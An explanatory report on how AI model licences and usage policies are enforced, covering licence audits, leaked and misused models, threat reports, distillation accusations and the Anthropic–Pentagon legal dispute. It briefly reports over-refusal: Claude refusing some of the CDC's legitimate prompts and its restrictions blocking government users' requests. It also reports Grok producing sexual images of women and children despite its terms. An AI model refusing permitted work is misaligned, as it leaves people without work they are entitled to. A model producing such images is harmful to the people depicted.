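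The project's licence conflicted with the model's in 35.5 per cent of the links between a model and a project (128,568 of 362,424), nearly always because a permissive licence had replaced a restrictive one. Of these conflicts, 85 per cent involved a licence written for machine learning. Only 0.4 per cent of projects using models under such a licence were themselves under one. For copyleft licences, 25.3 per cent of projects kept copyleft, perhaps because programmers have had decades to learn what it requires.

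The 35.5 per cent figure depends heavily on the definition of a conflict. The rate was 1.1 per cent when Jewitt and colleagues applied compatibility rules from an earlier study, and 3.2 per cent when they applied the European Commission's rules. They consider those rules inadequate because the rules were designed for ordinary software and do not account for restrictions on use.

The rule used to identify the 128,568 licence conflicts may be too strict, and some of them may not be breaches. Many of the programs counted probably contain no copy of the model. Their code gives the model's name, and the computer downloads the weights from Hugging Face when somebody runs it. That person therefore gets the weights from a page that shows the original licence, and the programmer's MIT licence covers only the programmer's own code. Even so, someone who reads only the project's licence won't learn that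 the model has forbidden uses.

The same research group later checked compliance with a simpler duty, to keep the text and copyright notice of a permissive licence with the work. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) covers 124,278 supply chains, each running from a dataset to a model to an application. In 28,724 of them, all three had permissive licences, but 95.8 per cent of the models in those chains lacked the required licence text.

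When a model came with its licence text and notice, only 5.75 per cent of the applications using it kept the notice. Yet 74.2 per cent of the applications had a complete licence and copyright notice in their own files, so developers evidently know how to attach one. The doubt about programs that only fetch a model applies here too. Still, if developers seldom copy a short notice, it seems unlikely that many write a list of forbidden uses into a new contract, as OpenRAIL requires.

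These audits measure whether licence terms are passed on, not whether anyone uses a model for a forbidden purpose. A company that includes Llama's licence in every product could still violate its ban on military use, and a student who deletes the licence file might use the model only for permitted purposes, such as summarising lecture notes.

McDuff and colleagues consider tools for tracking adherence "severely lacking". They suggest channels for public complaints, and research into watermarks (hidden patterns in a model's output) and fingerprints that identify a model. A watermark could show which model produced a fake photograph, but the supplier would still have to find the photograph and identify the person who made it.

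### Forbidden uses that came to light

In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some at institutes under the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had built a military tool on Meta's Llama 2. The tool, ChatBIT, was meant to gather and process intelligence and help with operational decisions. The researchers had described it in a paper that June but didn't say there whether the army was using it. Meta replied that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised and broke its acceptable use policy. It also played down the importance of a single outdated model when China was spending so heavily on AI.

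Three days after the report, Meta announced that it would let American government agencies and contractors use Llama for defence and national security work. Scale AI, one of the contractors, presented a version called Defense Llama the same day, so it must have started work before the announcement, presumably with Meta's agreement. The ban therefore seems to have influenced American contractors with a business relationship to protect, who worked with Meta's permission, but not the Chinese researchers, who went ahead without it. The comparison is loose, because Meta would have been very unlikely to give the Chinese army permission.

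Reuters could report the case only because the researchers had published their work. A military laboratory that had not published would probably have escaped notice. The ban matters less to the Chinese army now than in 2024, because China has strong open-weight models of its own.

Image models released with use restrictions have caused more direct harm. Almost all licences for Stable Diffusion and similar models prohibit making sexual images of real people without their consent, according to Henderson and Lemley. People have still repeatedly modified such models to make these images, and some have built websites that sell the service. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of a group of these sites under California's law on unlawful business practices. By June 2025, according to the city, ten sites had shut down or become unavailable in California. The models' suppliers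 did not bring the suit, and the city did not need their licences to bring it.

In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that makes a programming assistant, launched a model called Composer 2. Less than a day later, according to Tech Newsday's *Cursor's Composer 2 launch sparks scrutiny over undisclosed model foundation*, a developer noticed an identifier in the software's responses that pointed to Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as the underlying model. Kimi K2.5's licence required companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently. Cursor reportedly earned more than that, but its product didn't mention Kimi.

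Moonshot at first raised concerns about a breach, then confirmed that Cursor was using the model under an authorised commercial arrangement. As with the Android developers who had paid for a PDF program, outsiders couldn't tell a breach from a private deal. The display clause protects credit and doesn't address harm. Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), written for the earlier Kimi K2, otherwise lets people deal in the software "without restriction". Even so, the case shows how quickly a large company's use can be discovered when its product is public and thousands of programmers are curious about it.

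As of early December 2026, no supplier is publicly known to have sued over responsible-use terms, and none has announced that it ended a particular user's licence for an open-weight model because of harmful use.

Meta released the first LLaMA only to approved researchers in February 2023, and it leaked within about a week. Meta sent copyright notices to websites that hosted unofficial copies, but gave up as the copies multiplied and some recipients disputed the notices. UK Biobank also struggles to control data that researchers have already downloaded, but it at least knows which institutions received a copy.

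### The legal case against the terms

Henderson and Lemley first question whether copyright covers a model's weights. American copyright requires a human author. The US Copyright Office doesn't regard someone who prompts an image generator as the author of the picture, and compares that person to a customer instructing an artist. Henderson and Lemley think the same reasoning applies to training, because engineers choose the data and the method, but an automatic process sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. The weights are also functional, and copyright doesn't cover procedures or methods of operation.

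Henderson and Lemley distinguish model weights from compiled programs, which copyright protects even though people can't read them either. They argue that a compiler translates code that a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights. They also doubt that a supplier could successfully claim the weights as a compilation of its training data, because suppliers generally don't own that data and collecting whatever is available on the internet takes too little creativity to qualify.

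If model weights have no copyright, a licence condition like the one in Jacobsen's case loses most of its force, because nobody needs permission to copy them. Revoking the licence then takes nothing away from the user.

The supplier could still sue for breach of contract, but copyright law might displace the claim, as it did in X's case against Bright Data. Henderson and Lemley expect bans on building competing models to be the most likely to fail, because they restrict the copying of material that copyright doesn't protect. Bans on harmful use are more likely to survive. For example, a clause against impersonating people protects privacy more than it controls copying. American appeals courts disagree about how broadly copyright law displaces contract claims, so the result could depend on where the supplier sues.

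Even if a court held that the terms were a binding contract, the supplier might not gain much, since it would still struggle to prove a loss and couldn't bind people who got the model from somebody else. Laws against hacking probably don't help either. Henderson and Lemley think a court would be unlikely to treat removing the safety training from a downloaded model as unauthorised access, because the supplier has already handed over the whole model.

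This argument concerns American law, and no court has ruled on it as applied to a model's weights. The European Union separately protects databases that took substantial investment to make, which might give a supplier another claim there, but it is unsettled whether weights would count as a database.

Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislators to forbid harmful uses directly. Congress did so for one such use in May 2025 with the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The law applies regardless of the model used or its licence terms.

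### The case that companies comply anyway

McDuff and colleagues argued in 2024 that restrictions deter people "even without aggressive enforcement", because corporations have legal teams that check compliance with the agreements they adopt, but they offer no measurements. Henderson and Lemley partly agree, expecting some companies to obey terms that a court might not uphold, to avoid the expense of a lawsuit they would probably win. They have also seen AI companies threaten to enforce their terms.

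Licence terms can change what a large platform does without any lawsuit. In June 2024 Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, temporarily banned everything based on Stable Diffusion 3 because it considered the licence unclear. Its concern was about commercial rights rather than harm. Stability AI replaced the licence within weeks.

Terms also seem to influence what AI researchers consider acceptable. Some have described training a model on a competitor's output as stealing. One prominent researcher reportedly left Google in 2023 over the company's alleged training on ChatGPT's output, which Google denied. Similarly, people in the experiments on noncompetes gave weight to clauses they had been told were unenforceable.

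The same respect for terms can discourage useful work. Llama 3.2's policy forbids users to remove the model's safety measures and makes no exception for research. Henderson and Lemley worry that this deters good-faith safety testing while doing little to stop people who mean harm. Celera's contract similarly led geneticists to do less research, even where the terms allowed it.

The two sides mostly describe different users. The evidence of compliance comes from companies with reputations and assets to lose, and it mainly concerns commercial terms. The evidence of violations comes from a foreign military laboratory and website operators who were already risking prosecution. For a private user of a downloaded model, the chances of detection and enforcement and the likely penalty are all close to zero, so the deterrence formula implies that only the user's own scruples would lead them to comply.

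The effect a harm clause can have therefore depends on who would do the harm. OpenRAIL's ban on predicting crime is aimed at a product that a software company might sell to police forces. Such a company probably has a lawyer, and its customers may ask which model it used. A ban on abusive images is aimed largely at people who act anonymously and have no legal department.

Nobody has counted how many companies dropped a plan because of a model's licence. Researchers could measure something close to this by comparing the products developers build on Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, since Google changed its terms between the two. Llama could serve as a control because its restrictions remained. Researchers would have to allow for Gemma 4 being a better model, and they would see only public products.

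### California's compulsory licence term

California's AI Transparency Act applies to companies whose image, video or audio generators have more than a million monthly users. These companies must put a hidden marker in what their systems produce, so that others can identify it as AI-made. A company that licenses its system must require the licensee by contract to keep the system capable of adding the marker. If the company learns that a licensee has removed this capability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system.

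Henderson and Lemley call this "a best-effort approach with very little incentive to comply", because they doubt that anyone could enforce the contract. The statute is somewhat stronger than they suggest. The duty to stop using the system after revocation comes from the law, so it doesn't depend on copyright in the weights. The state attorney general and local government lawyers can ask a court to order a licensee to stop. A supplier that breaks the law faces a penalty of $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

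The supplier has a duty to revoke only once it knows about the change, so it has little reason to look for one. The duty also depends on the supplier being able to identify the licensee, and many people who download a model leave no more than a username.

A 2025 amendment delayed the law's start from January to August 2026. From January 2027, it also prohibits websites that offer models for download from knowingly making available a system that fails to add the required markers. A site such as Hugging Face can remove a model within minutes, which the model's supplier can't do once others have copied it. Someone who strips out the marker could still run the model at home, but would find it harder to distribute the altered version.

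## Use restrictions on AI models reached through an account

Most people use the strongest AI models through an account, and the models run on the supplier's or a partner's servers. The supplier can therefore usually see what users ask for and cut them off, unlike the supplier of an open-weight model that forbids the same uses.

### What hosting adds to the words

Anthropic's model Claude is a convenient example because a lawsuit documented its safeguards. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes three layers in the commercial version. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values, which leads it to refuse some requests. Automated safeguards look for harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Users also agree to a usage policy. Only the policy is a use restriction, since the other two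 layers would work even on users who had never read the policy.

| Control | What it does | What the written term adds |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and location checks | Keep some people out and make it harder to return after a ban | Grounds for turning someone away |
| Logs | Record what each account asked for | Notice that the supplier may look |
| Automated detection | Picks out suspicious accounts | A definition of what to look for |
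| Refusal by the model | Withholds the help | Very little |
| Account closure | Ends access | A contractual right to close the account |

Contractual terms can fail on a hosted model too if no working controls enforce them. From late December 2025, people used xAI's Grok to turn photographs of women and children into sexual images. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of at least 20,000 images within about two weeks. The images of children broke xAI's terms, but the model made them anyway, and users seem to have reported the problem before xAI's systems caught it. In mid-January, after regulators intervened, xAI announced that Grok would refuse to edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes.

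### What the companies' threat reports show

AI companies publish reports on misuse they have stopped. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. The misuse included covert political campaigns, scams, hacking, and attempts by people linked to governments to build surveillance tools.

These networks are a tiny, selected part of enforcement. On its transparency page, Anthropic reports closing about 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. Users appealed about 52,000 of those closures, and Anthropic reversed about 1,700, or 3 per cent of those appealed. The 3 per cent isn't an error rate, because most users didn't appeal and Anthropic was judging its own decisions. The total number of closures also doesn't separate users who were doing harm from those who had, for example, signed up from a country where Claude isn't available.

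Some of the bans came after users had already done damage. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. That November it attributed a spying campaign against about 30 targets to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic had detected the campaign in mid-September and spent the next ten days investigating, closing accounts as it identified them. The hackers had already broken into a few of the targets. Anthropic didn't say how long they had been using Claude before it noticed, so the ten days cover only its response.

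Banned users also come back. OpenAI closed accounts belonging to an Iranian influence operation, Storm-2035, in August 2024. Its June 2025 report includes the same operation again, under the heading of "recidivist" activity. How much a ban achieves depends on how quickly the supplier finds an account and how long the user takes to replace it. If detection takes D days and a replacement takes R days, the user is locked out for this share of the time:

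R / (D + R)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a supplier takes 20 days to find and close each account, and the user takes two days to get another. The user is locked out 9 per cent of the time. That share would rise to 50 per cent if identity checks stretched the two days to 20, or if the supplier found each account in two days instead of 20. The companies don't regularly publish how long either step takes.

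Substitution is even harder for a supplier to see, but OpenAI's February 2026 report includes a rare observed case. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. Weeks later the same user asked it to edit a status report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The refusal may still have made the campaign worse or slower.

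None of this is much evidence about the effect of the terms themselves. Extortionists and spies would presumably ignore a usage policy. Like the well-known cut-offs, threat reports leave out businesses that dropped an idea after reading the terms and users who were never caught. The companies also choose which cases to publish, and outsiders can rarely check them.

Suppliers seldom go beyond closing accounts. One exception was in December 2024, when Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen customer credentials to reach image models on its servers and sold access to others. A court let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on. But the case rested mainly on laws against hacking and fraud, which would have applied without any acceptable use policy.

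### Bans on training rival models

Several suppliers forbid customers to train a competing model on their model's answers, a technique called distillation. Some developers take this restriction seriously, even when, as far as is known, nobody has threatened them. In 2023, Stanford researchers released Alpaca, a small model trained on OpenAI's output, for academic use only and gave OpenAI's terms as one of the reasons.

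The largest alleged breaches involve Chinese developers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The same month OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models, and Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at copying Gemini's reasoning.

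These figures come from the accusers, and the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much the rival models gained. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would be a small part of the data needed to train a leading model. But if the figures are right, the written ban had no visible effect on three large companies. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so they weren't supposed to have accounts at all.

Anthropic responded by tightening checks on new accounts, building better detection and sharing technical evidence with other AI companies. It says it caught MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Closing the accounts could stop further copying but couldn't recover the answers MiniMax already had.

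No American supplier is publicly known to have sued any of the three. A supplier that sued would have to pursue defendants in China who had signed up under other names, and Henderson and Lemley expect bans on competing models to be the clauses that courts are least likely to enforce. A month after Anthropic's accusation, Moonshot was questioning whether Cursor had broken Moonshot's own licence terms.

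### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The US military's version of Claude kept some use restrictions but lost most of the controls. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and since March 2025 the Pentagon has had access to Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through Anthropic's partners. The usage policy for this work allowed much that the commercial policy forbids, including offensive hacking, but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

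The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called this policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts or the risk score that a monitoring program gave each one.

The Pentagon worked under these terms for more than a year. It granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That autumn, during talks about putting Claude on a new military platform, it told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put wording similar to "all lawful uses" into all the department's AI contracts.

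Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to make lethal decisions without human control, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. The Pentagon held that the law and elected leaders should decide how the military fights. A Justice Department lawyer later told judges that Anthropic was in effect demanding "an operational veto", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

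The Pentagon also said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was true, the two prohibitions weren't changing what it did, and the argument was about who should decide on such uses. Yet it fought hard to remove terms it could have broken without Anthropic seeing. This suggests officials expected their own lawyers and contractors to obey the terms, though they may just have objected to them on principle.

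On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would either declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Amodei refused on 26 February, saying Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

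The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company. On 3 March he formally designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. A day later Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Amodei, sent new contract wording with the comment "I think we are very close here," but they never reached an agreement.

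### What the rivals accepted

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of Trump's order. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, but said the contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and using its models to direct autonomous weapons. OpenAI argued that its deal was safer than Anthropic's (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*) because its models would run only in the cloud, with its safeguards in place and its security-cleared staff involved. In a memo to his employees, Amodei called those safeguards "safety theater".

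OpenAI is right that controls would add something to a promise nobody can check. But the controls would help only if OpenAI's staff saw enough of the classified work to recognise a breach and were willing to act on it, and no outsider has been able to test either condition.

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI on its classified networks. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. DW reported that the Pentagon described the purpose as "lawful operational use".

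### Two courts, two results

Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts, as the two laws required. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The law at issue in her court concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and she saw no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage anything. Once the Pentagon has a copy of Claude, Anthropic can't alter it or shut it down.

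*Judge* (Huamani, 2026) reports that government lawyers had argued that AI models are too large and opaque for the Pentagon to evaluate as it would hardware. Judge Lin noted that the same is true of other companies' models. She set aside the designation and blocked both Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose another supplier.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2–1 against Anthropic on the other designation, which rests on a 2018 law that also covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that the law does not require a bad motive, because the definition depends on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

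The majority accepted that the Pentagon had reason to worry about the model as well as the contract. Restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic denied having any "kill switch", but the judges replied that the company shapes every new version through training and that the Pentagon can't keep using an old one indefinitely (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). They also disagreed with Lin about the motive. In their view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions on AI safety.

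Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at deception and subversion, which doesn't describe a contractor that openly enforces its own terms. CCIA, a technology trade association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, fears that ordinary licence terms could now make a supplier a security risk. Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief for the government, takes the opposite side in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objecting to a supplier of critical technology reserving control over lawful military uses.

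Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, argued on 20 November that the court will probably do so, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now the designation stands, and Claude remains excluded from the Pentagon's systems.

### A customer stronger than its supplier

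In most of the earlier cases, the supplier could threaten to withhold something the customer needed, but here the customer, the Pentagon, made the threats. It could switch suppliers, try to compel Anthropic to serve it, or shut the company out of other business. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

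The government can also change the rules for all suppliers. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a presidential memo in June barred suppliers from disabling or modifying, without government approval, a model that troops depend on. This removes the one sanction that a supplier hosting a model can normally apply by itself, and that Microsoft used in part against Unit 8200.

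By September the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic. The switch took more than six months, so losing Claude was inconvenient. But unlike the prisons that wanted pentobarbital, the Pentagon had eight other companies ready to sell to it. Those companies have also seen what happened to Anthropic when it refused. Judge Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between agreeing and being designated.

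Its leverage wasn't total, however, because other parts of the government were eager to use Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, even during the dispute. The National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began deploying it in April.

### What a supplier can see on classified systems

On 28 February 2026, the day after Trump's order, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed an estimated 120 children. The Pentagon had struck 1,000 targets in 24 hours with the help of a platform that ran Claude. Amodei said in June that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used*, 2026). But he said it hadn't broken Anthropic's rules, because "a human made that final call, not Claude" (quoted by Amnesty International USA). The Pentagon had not released its investigation by then.

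Anthropic had no records of its own to check this against. Its reading of the prohibition is also permissive, since Claude could suggest a target without a breach as long as a person approved the strike. Compliance with a term that depends on who made the final decision is particularly hard to check from outside, because the prompts and answers could be the same whether a person reviewed the suggestions carefully or approved everything on the screen.

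After a military operation abroad, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in it. Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection, but Michael still cited the question as one reason for treating Anthropic as a risk. Suppliers that can't see how customers use their models have to ask, and they will probably ask less if asking could lose them the customer.

### Researchers caught by broad terms

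Controls that stop criminals also stop people with legitimate reasons for making the same request. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A graduate student is less likely to get that kind of help.

Davidson and colleagues compared the November 2025 terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's were the most extensive. They forbade using Claude to infer people's emotions except for medical or safety reasons, which seems to exclude a lot of ordinary research on public opinion and loneliness. OpenAI required approval for any national security use, but Davidson and colleagues found no link to an application. Psychologists often deceive participants for part of an experiment, and it is unclear whether they may use a chatbot to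 do so if its terms forbid deception. The terms also appear to prohibit testing how easily users can get past a model's safeguards, although outsiders need such tests to check whether the safeguards work.

Davidson and colleagues analysed documents and didn't interview researchers, so they can't say how many gave up a project, switched models or ignored the terms. One known case is from early 2024, when the image company Midjourney repeatedly banned an artist, Reid Southen, who was showing that its model could reproduce frames from films. Hundreds of researchers then signed an open letter asking AI companies not to suspend people for good-faith testing.

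Undisclosed controls can also spoil research without stopping it, because a scientist who doesn't know a request was downgraded could publish results that misstate the model's ability. In June 2026, after a backlash, Anthropic promised to tell users when it rejects or downgrades a request over national security concerns (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

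Davidson and colleagues propose a standard addendum that would permit genuine research with ethical oversight. Somebody would have to decide which projects qualify, as NIH's committees do for genetic data. That would take staff and time, but applicants would get an answer before starting work, instead of learning that their project isn't allowed when the provider closes their account.
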